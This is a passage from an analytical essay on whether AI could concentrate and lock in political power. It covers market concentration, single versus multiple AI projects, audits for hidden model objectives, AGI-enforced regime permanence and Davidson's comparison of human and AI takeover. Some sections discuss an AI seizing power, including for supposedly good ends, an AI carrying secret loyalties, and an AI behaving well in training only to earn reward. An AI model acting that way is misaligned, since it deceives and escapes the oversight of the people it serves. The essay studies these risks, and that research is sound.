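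Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens' taxes. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country with strong institutions may be able to live on AI revenue without losing its democracy.

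Pensioners are another reason to doubt that people need to be economically useful to have influence. They do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. However, they rely on elections and courts that soldiers, officials and workers help to protect. Nobody knows how well those institutions would hold up if the whole population did as little paid work as pensioners do.

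Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this theory includes the pressures that would reduce people's influence but leaves out how they would fight back. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise and demand new laws long before AI can replace them. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a strong objection to the idea that people's influence would decline smoothly. But upheaval could also give a government an excuse to take emergency powers, so resistance would not necessarily keep power dispersed.

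### How concentrated AI was in late 2026

By December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had the strongest publicly available models, and the leading developers had stronger unreleased ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. Most industries have more than three leading companies, but these three have to compete with each other and with cheaper models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects fierce competition from open models to keep AI prices below the value customers get.

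The companies were growing very fast but still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, its yearly revenue would be about a tenth of Walmart's. The evidence on whether AI is displacing workers across the economy is mixed, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026).

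One company could pull further ahead of others if AI sped up the company's research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that formed part of the evidence. In November, after seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

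METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so this does not show that the company was advancing faster than its competitors. If every company doubled its pace, a lead worth six months of work at the old pace would take rivals only three months to make up. The public also can't examine the whole case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

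Work on cryptography, which keeps online data private, shows how much these companies can know that others don't. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

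Secrecy was probably the right choice, because publication could have helped criminals before anyone had time to replace the algorithms. But secrecy left two companies and a few government agencies with knowledge that affects almost everyone who uses the internet. Both companies made such discoveries, so neither had a monopoly on the ability, and a less careful developer might soon acquire it.

### Why power might stay dispersed

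Competition is the simplest reason to expect AI not to concentrate power. If several companies sell similar models, none can charge very high prices or deny a customer access to AI, because customers can switch to a competitor. The ability to build AI could also spread if developers relied less on enormous training runs and more on giving a model extra computing time to work on each problem. Rival states also have reasons to stop any one country or company from becoming dominant.

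Competition among companies does less to protect people from their own government, because ten companies could all sell surveillance software to the same president. Cheap access to AI also gives people only limited protection, because a citizen with an excellent AI assistant has much less computing power than a company running a million copies of the same model.

Courts, elections and regulators offer more direct protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, even as AI becomes a larger part of the economy. It leaves open who will receive the economic gains. So far, money has not given AI companies control of elections, and their campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms. AI could also help voters by making government more transparent or finding policies that many people agree on.

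But these institutions work slowly. If AI transformed an economy between two elections, voters would be reacting to decisions that companies and officials had made years earlier. People with power today, including members of Congress and the owners of other industries, would have strong reasons to resist, but they could do so only if they understood what was happening in time.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people who could no longer stop the economy by going on strike might still force governments to listen to them because they could cause a lot of destruction, perhaps with engineered viruses. Trammell and Patel hope that people would have enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. It is hard to see how a society could achieve that balance when a single attacker might start a pandemic.

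### One AI project or several

Some people want governments to merge the leading AI companies into a single project, run by one country or jointly by several. A developer without rivals would have less reason to rush or to skip safety tests. In a 2016 mathematical model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that adding teams to a race can increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. A single project could also limit access to capabilities useful for making weapons.

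The main objection to merging AI projects is that it would remove the rivals who could expose or resist an abuse of power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this argument in 2024 against merging the Western projects, and added that a merger would not end the race with China and might intensify it. A single worldwide project would end the race, but nobody outside it could build a comparable system to challenge it.

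Whether a single AI project is safer than several racing companies depends on how likely the project is to seize power and whether the companies would fail together. Suppose each of three companies has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and there is a 2% chance that one of them seizes power. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 16%. An unhurried single project with a 3% chance of losing control would be safer only if its chance of seizing power was below about 13%. But the companies use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. If either all three would lose control or none would, that threshold falls to about 4%.

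Splitting control of a single AI project among its board members could reduce the danger, as long as they could form their own judgements. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a nine-member council runs American AI development, but the AI systems advising it subtly favour the company that built them. If the nine members judged independently, their average decision would have a standard deviation a third as large as a sole ruler's. If shared advice raised the correlation between their judgements to 0.9, it would still be 95% as large.

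Governments could also let several AI projects continue and make all of them meet the same safety rules. That would reduce the pressure to cut corners without putting one group in charge, but it requires regulators who can check what the companies are doing. Foreign developers would also have to follow similar rules, or domestic developers would still be racing against them.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

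Any safeguard has to limit governments as well as companies. Strict state control of AI companies would make it harder for a company executive to seize power but might make it easier for a president. Publicizing the risk of AI-enabled coups can also increase it, because powerful people who believe their rivals are planning one may try to act first.

One proposal is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. If the model that controlled all twenty military units in the earlier example refused to join a coup 99% of the time, the coup would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 12% under human commanders. But a single flaw in the model would affect every unit, and anyone who could retrain the model could make it stop refusing. Buying models from several developers would limit how many units one flaw could affect, provided that the models didn't share the same flaws.

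An AI that obeys the law could still help someone concentrate power. In 1933, the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, so many of the regime's later orders were formally legal. In an existing dictatorship, perfectly law-abiding AI would enforce the dictator's laws more reliably than human police do. In a disputed election, an AI might have to decide which of two people was the lawful president before any court had ruled.

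Audits could look for secret loyalties by testing a model in many situations, examining its training data and studying its internal workings. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only interact with the model, failed. Real auditors might face a harder task, because a company hiding a secret loyalty could restrict their access and might have better AI than they do.

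Several auditors would help only if they used different methods, because auditors who relied on the same tool might all miss the same loyalty. Even a successful audit is useful only if somebody can act on the result. METR could publish its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, but publishing criticism doesn't give it the power to stop a company.

Sharing access to the best AI would keep any one group from having a large advantage. Legislatures, courts and auditors could use models as good as those of the companies and agencies they supervise, and other democracies could build their own data centres. But wider access also lets more people misuse dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, it planned to give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities at first, according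 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That reduces the danger from criminals but lets a company decide whom to trust. Giving a legislature's security staff supervised access would add far fewer potential attackers than a public release.

Tighter security inside AI companies slows the spread of technology to competitors, which helps the leaders stay ahead, but it also makes it harder for an employee or a spy to give a model a secret loyalty. 80,000 Hours expects the second effect to be larger.

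Other proposals aim to spread the wealth that AI creates. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the machines, or a universal basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by capital taxes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also describes economists' work on taxes on robots and computing power, and on windfall clauses, under which companies promise to share exceptionally large profits.

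Capital taxes are hard to collect if investors can move their money. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new capital in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much after around a decade. If robots that build robots earned 100% a year, this would take no more than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need worldwide agreement, and admit that this would be difficult.

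Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 50% tax means investments must earn 8% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. This objection would be weaker in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, because there would be hardly any wages left to fall, though the tax would still slow growth. Taxing land and other natural resources would avoid the problem, but they account for only about 5% of income.

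Money also does not guarantee influence. A government that pays everyone a basic income can threaten to withhold it. Owning capital is more secure, but people might sell their shares when they need cash, or a fund manager might cast all their votes. If the state held the capital for them in one large fund, whoever controlled the government would also control most of the economy. Countries without leading AI companies would also be unable to tax much of the capital, because it would be abroad.

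## Whether AI could make concentrated power permanent

Stalin ruled the Soviet Union for almost thirty years, and within a few years of his death his successors had released most of the prisoners in his labour camps. Every past dictator eventually died or lost power, so a country's fortunes over a century depend on a series of rulers.

Suppose a country has T rulers one after another, each in office for the same length of time. If their qualities are independent and equally varied,

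variance of the average outcome = one ruler's variance / T

If a new ruler takes over every seven years, about fourteen rule in a century. The standard deviation of the century's average is 27% of what it would be if a single ruler governed throughout.

Rulers often resemble their predecessors, who may have chosen them. If each ruler's quality has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous ruler's, and the correlation halves with each further succession, a country needs about three times as many rulers for their average quality to be as steady as it would be if they were unrelated. But if a ruler never leaves, or passes the same goals unchanged to every successor, good and bad rulers no longer average out.

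Replacing rulers has a disadvantage when a mistake is irreversible, because each new ruler might be reckless. If each has a 1% chance of being reckless enough to start a war that destroys civilisation, the chance that at least one of fourteen rulers is that reckless is 13%, compared with 1% for a single permanent ruler. However, a permanent ruler has a whole century to make such a mistake, so this comparison favours permanence only if the danger comes from the ruler's character and doesn't grow with time in office.

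### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and influences policy. Iran, for example, had one regime under its last two shahs and another after the 1979 revolution. Autocratic leaders stayed in power for about seven years on average, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2% chance of falling in any year, compared with about 13% for military regimes. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

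If a regime has the same chance h of falling every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)^n.

| Yearly chance of falling | Average duration | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, about average for an autocracy | 14 years | 0.07% | practically none |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | practically none |
| 2%, about average for a monarchy | 50 years | 13% | practically none |
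| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year will almost certainly fall within a century, but if technology cut that chance to 0.1%, the regime would probably survive the century.

The actual chance that a regime breaks down varies a lot from year to year. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. About 20% of existing regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, compared with 1% to 5% a year between 1880 and the First World War. Regimes were less likely to break down in rich countries and when the economy was growing quickly. If that pattern continued, rapid economic growth from AI could help a dictatorship survive even without better surveillance or robot soldiers.

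Coups were the most common way these regimes ended, but the people in power also often changed the rules themselves, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites research finding that coups account for about a third of the cases in which individual autocrats lose office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have become a less common way of removing autocrats and popular revolts a more common one. AI that replaced soldiers and monitored crowds would weaken both threats, because coups need soldiers and revolts need crowds.

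Rulers also have strong personal reasons to want such technology. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators who lost power faced exile, prison or death. When personalist regimes gave way to democracy, only 36% of their leaders escaped all three.

### How AI could keep a regime in power

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in a 2008 essay whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, were short-lived by nature or by luck. In extracts published as *What the Future Holds*, Caplan notes that Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, while Soviet and Chinese rule became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime must solve the problem of succession to last. To keep up with freer rivals, it has to expose its future leaders to foreign influences, which may weaken their belief in the system.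 He therefore thinks the great dangers are technology that makes succession easier and any movement towards a world government, which would have no freer rivals.

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, might solve the succession problem. Part of the argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A government would write down the rules it wanted to preserve and train an AGI to enforce them. It would also build police and military machines that obeyed those rules and stopped anyone from building disloyal ones. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places to protect it from destruction. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original AGI to check that their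 goals had stayed the same.

Copies protect very well against separate accidents. If each of five sites had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all five that year would be one in ten billion. But a hacker might find a flaw that every copy shared. If an attack had a 0.1% chance each year of disabling all the copies and bringing down the regime, the regime would have at most a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, however many copies it kept.

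A ruler could also avoid succession by living indefinitely, perhaps through medicine that stopped ageing. Forethought imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime might hardly need repression if it could design its own population. Developers could choose what AI citizens wanted, and governments might eventually do the same for children. People might also alter their own minds to make their loyalty to a party or a religion unshakeable.

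Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For it to work, the chance of losing power has to shrink fast enough from one period to the next. If the chance stays at 10%, the government will eventually lose power, and it has less than an even chance of surviving the first seven periods, which add up to 1,270 years. If the chance halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power.

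Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if nobody could have predicted its long-run outcome beforehand, but far fewer possibilities remain realistic afterwards. With a permanent ruler, the range of outcomes is wide before anyone knows who the ruler will be and narrow once that person is in charge. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is as if three independent coin tosses with equal stakes decided the future, and the first happened this century. With a permanent ruler, the first toss would decide nearly everything. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, since nobody has the data to calculate it.

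Lock-in can happen without a dictator. Two countries could lock in a treaty by building machines to enforce it, which might prevent a war. If distant star systems turned out to be easy to defend, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, whether that was one government or thousands of separate groups.

### What could still bring a regime down

Even if the machines were loyal, someone would need the authority to correct their mistakes, and rivals inside the government would want it. The regime could prevent such a struggle by making its rules impossible to change, but then it couldn't fix bad ones. Copies of the ruler might also fight over this authority. Stalin had most of Lenin's other leading colleagues killed, and each copy of Stalin would know that the others were capable of doing the same.

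Written rules also leave room for error. Forethought compares reloading the original AGI to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the American constitution. But in 1791, less than four years after they had helped to draft it, the two men disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. An AGI might answer more consistently, but its answers could be far from what its makers wanted in situations they had not foreseen. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a goal reliably, let alone make it keep the same goal through centuries of learning. A system that stopped learning would be easier to preserve but worse at handling new situations.

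Values have tended to drift when power passes to new people. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions bring ruthless believers to power, with little hope of improvement until the founding generation has died. A reader doubted that hereditary succession, as in North Korea, would reliably preserve the founder's brutality, because the children of extreme parents tend to be less extreme. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Communist Party and then dismantled much of its control. Surveillance of the public would not have prevented that, because the change came from the leader himself. An AI with authority over every human leader might have prevented it, but few ambitious politicians would want to give one authority over themselves.

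Outsiders can also end a regime that is secure at home. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1615 by Djuve and colleagues' dating, tightly restricted foreign contact and stayed in power for about 250 years without modern technology. Their government fell within fifteen years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. A country whose rules could never change might similarly fall behind its rivals, unless weapons technology favored defenders so strongly that being weaker no longer mattered. In the past, such advantages have been temporary, as when castles protected their owners only until attackers had good cannon.

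A world government would have no foreign rivals, but someone would have to establish it first. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that no totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says such outcomes are not particularly likely. Any estimate is a guess, because the technology that would determine the outcome doesn't exist yet.

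### What a permanent ruler would want

Even a well-meaning ruler might use permanent power in ways that most people would hate. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) claims that AI may give some people vast power, and that people who agree about what is good in today's world may want very different things once they have it. The result may therefore be a catastrophe by the standards of most others.

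For example, a Christian and a utilitarian might both work to reduce poverty today. With control of the whole future, the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, while the utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might replace people with machines that felt intense pleasure and knew nothing of the real world. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, explains that such people agree in ordinary life because they developed their moral systems to fit the same familiar cases, such as the wrongness of stealing from the poor. The systems differ mainly in unfamiliar cases. Scarcity can also turn a harmless difference into a conflict. Katja Grace, the page's main author, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, unless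 there is too little energy to do all the painting and reshaping.

How much would be lost depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose a good future needs ten things, including freedom, friendship and consciousness, and the ruler cares about only nine. If the ten are equally important and their values add up, the ruler's future could still be 90% as good as the best one, but it would be worth nothing if losing any one of them ruins the rest. For example, a galaxy of machines without consciousness might have the other nine in some outward form, but most people would see little value in it.

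AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people might largely agree on what is good if they reflected for long enough. An immortal ruler with superhuman advisers would have plenty of time to reflect but might not want to. A good argument could not persuade a ruler who had altered his own mind to make his convictions unshakeable. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusions, and they see no reason to expect a violent struggle for power to favour people whose moral views are right.

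### Takeover by a person or by an AI

An AI system with goals of its own might also take permanent control. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking this would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to take over. Evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He therefore expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person.

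An AI that seized power would have worse values than the average AI, because its training would have failed in some important way. It could also have worse values than a person who seized power, even if AI systems are better than people on average. Suppose people's values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher scores are better. AI systems have an average of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows what future systems will want. If both follow a bell curve and only those who score below −1 seize power, the people who do so score −1.5 on average, while the AI systems score −2.8.

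Davidson thinks this kind of calculation is too pessimistic about AI, because whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts human control, and less on how good its goals are. An AI that wants people to flourish might take over to make sure they do. If willingness to seize power had nothing to do with the quality of an AI's goals, the systems that took over would still have an average score of 1.

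The people most willing to seize control of the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic or sadistic. They might torture their enemies out of revenge, which an AI would have less reason to do. They might also handle threats from rivals stupidly, although good AI advisers could help with that. Davidson concedes that a secure ruler with unlimited wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people, and that future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success regardless of kindness.

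Several readers on the forum LessWrong objected to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards. If so, its kindness during training would be weak evidence of how it would use absolute power. Another pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their developers never intended, such as detecting the rulers in medical images instead of the tumours. A third thought Davidson would be right only if it were easy to give AI good values.

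Readers also argued that an AI takeover was more likely to cause extinction. They reasoned that almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and that most of what tyrants want from people, whether love or fear, requires those people to exist. As long as people survive, a terrible regime might give way to a better one. A commenter replied that past conquerors needed followers. If Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, the commenter said, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity, and AI companions might have satisfied his wish for admirers.

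The readers also disagreed about how far the harm from a human tyrant would reach. One thought most of the universe might turn out well, because few power-hungry people care what happens in distant galaxies. Another answered that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would strip those galaxies for energy.

The best reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI one is that things could later improve, but only if someone could remove the ruler or the ruler had a change of heart. If AI made both practically impossible, most of this advantage would disappear. Human and AI takeovers may also be hard to tell apart, since a person who ruled the world through AI would rely on it for nearly everything he knew and did.

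### Existential catastrophes other than extinction

A permanent regime that covered the world could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people stayed alive, because it could destroy most of humanity's potential. The most obvious case is a tyranny that keeps people poor, frightened and unable to resist. A permanent regime confined to one country would not be an existential catastrophe, because people elsewhere could still build a good future.

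A comfortable society could also be a catastrophe. Suppose a ruler designed his subjects to be content and used nearly all the galaxy's resources for monuments to himself. Nobody would suffer, but humanity would lose almost everything it could have achieved.

The victims might also be machines. If advanced AI systems can suffer, a state could deny them any protection and exploit them in enormous numbers. 80,000 Hours calls this "digital totalitarianism", and a society could practice it while treating its human citizens well. If people or machines suffered enough, such a future would be worse than an empty universe.

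Permanent rule might even leave less hope than extinction. Forethought estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, there might still be about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that this part of the universe stayed empty would be less than 25%. A regime that held the galaxy for ever could keep out all these possible successors.
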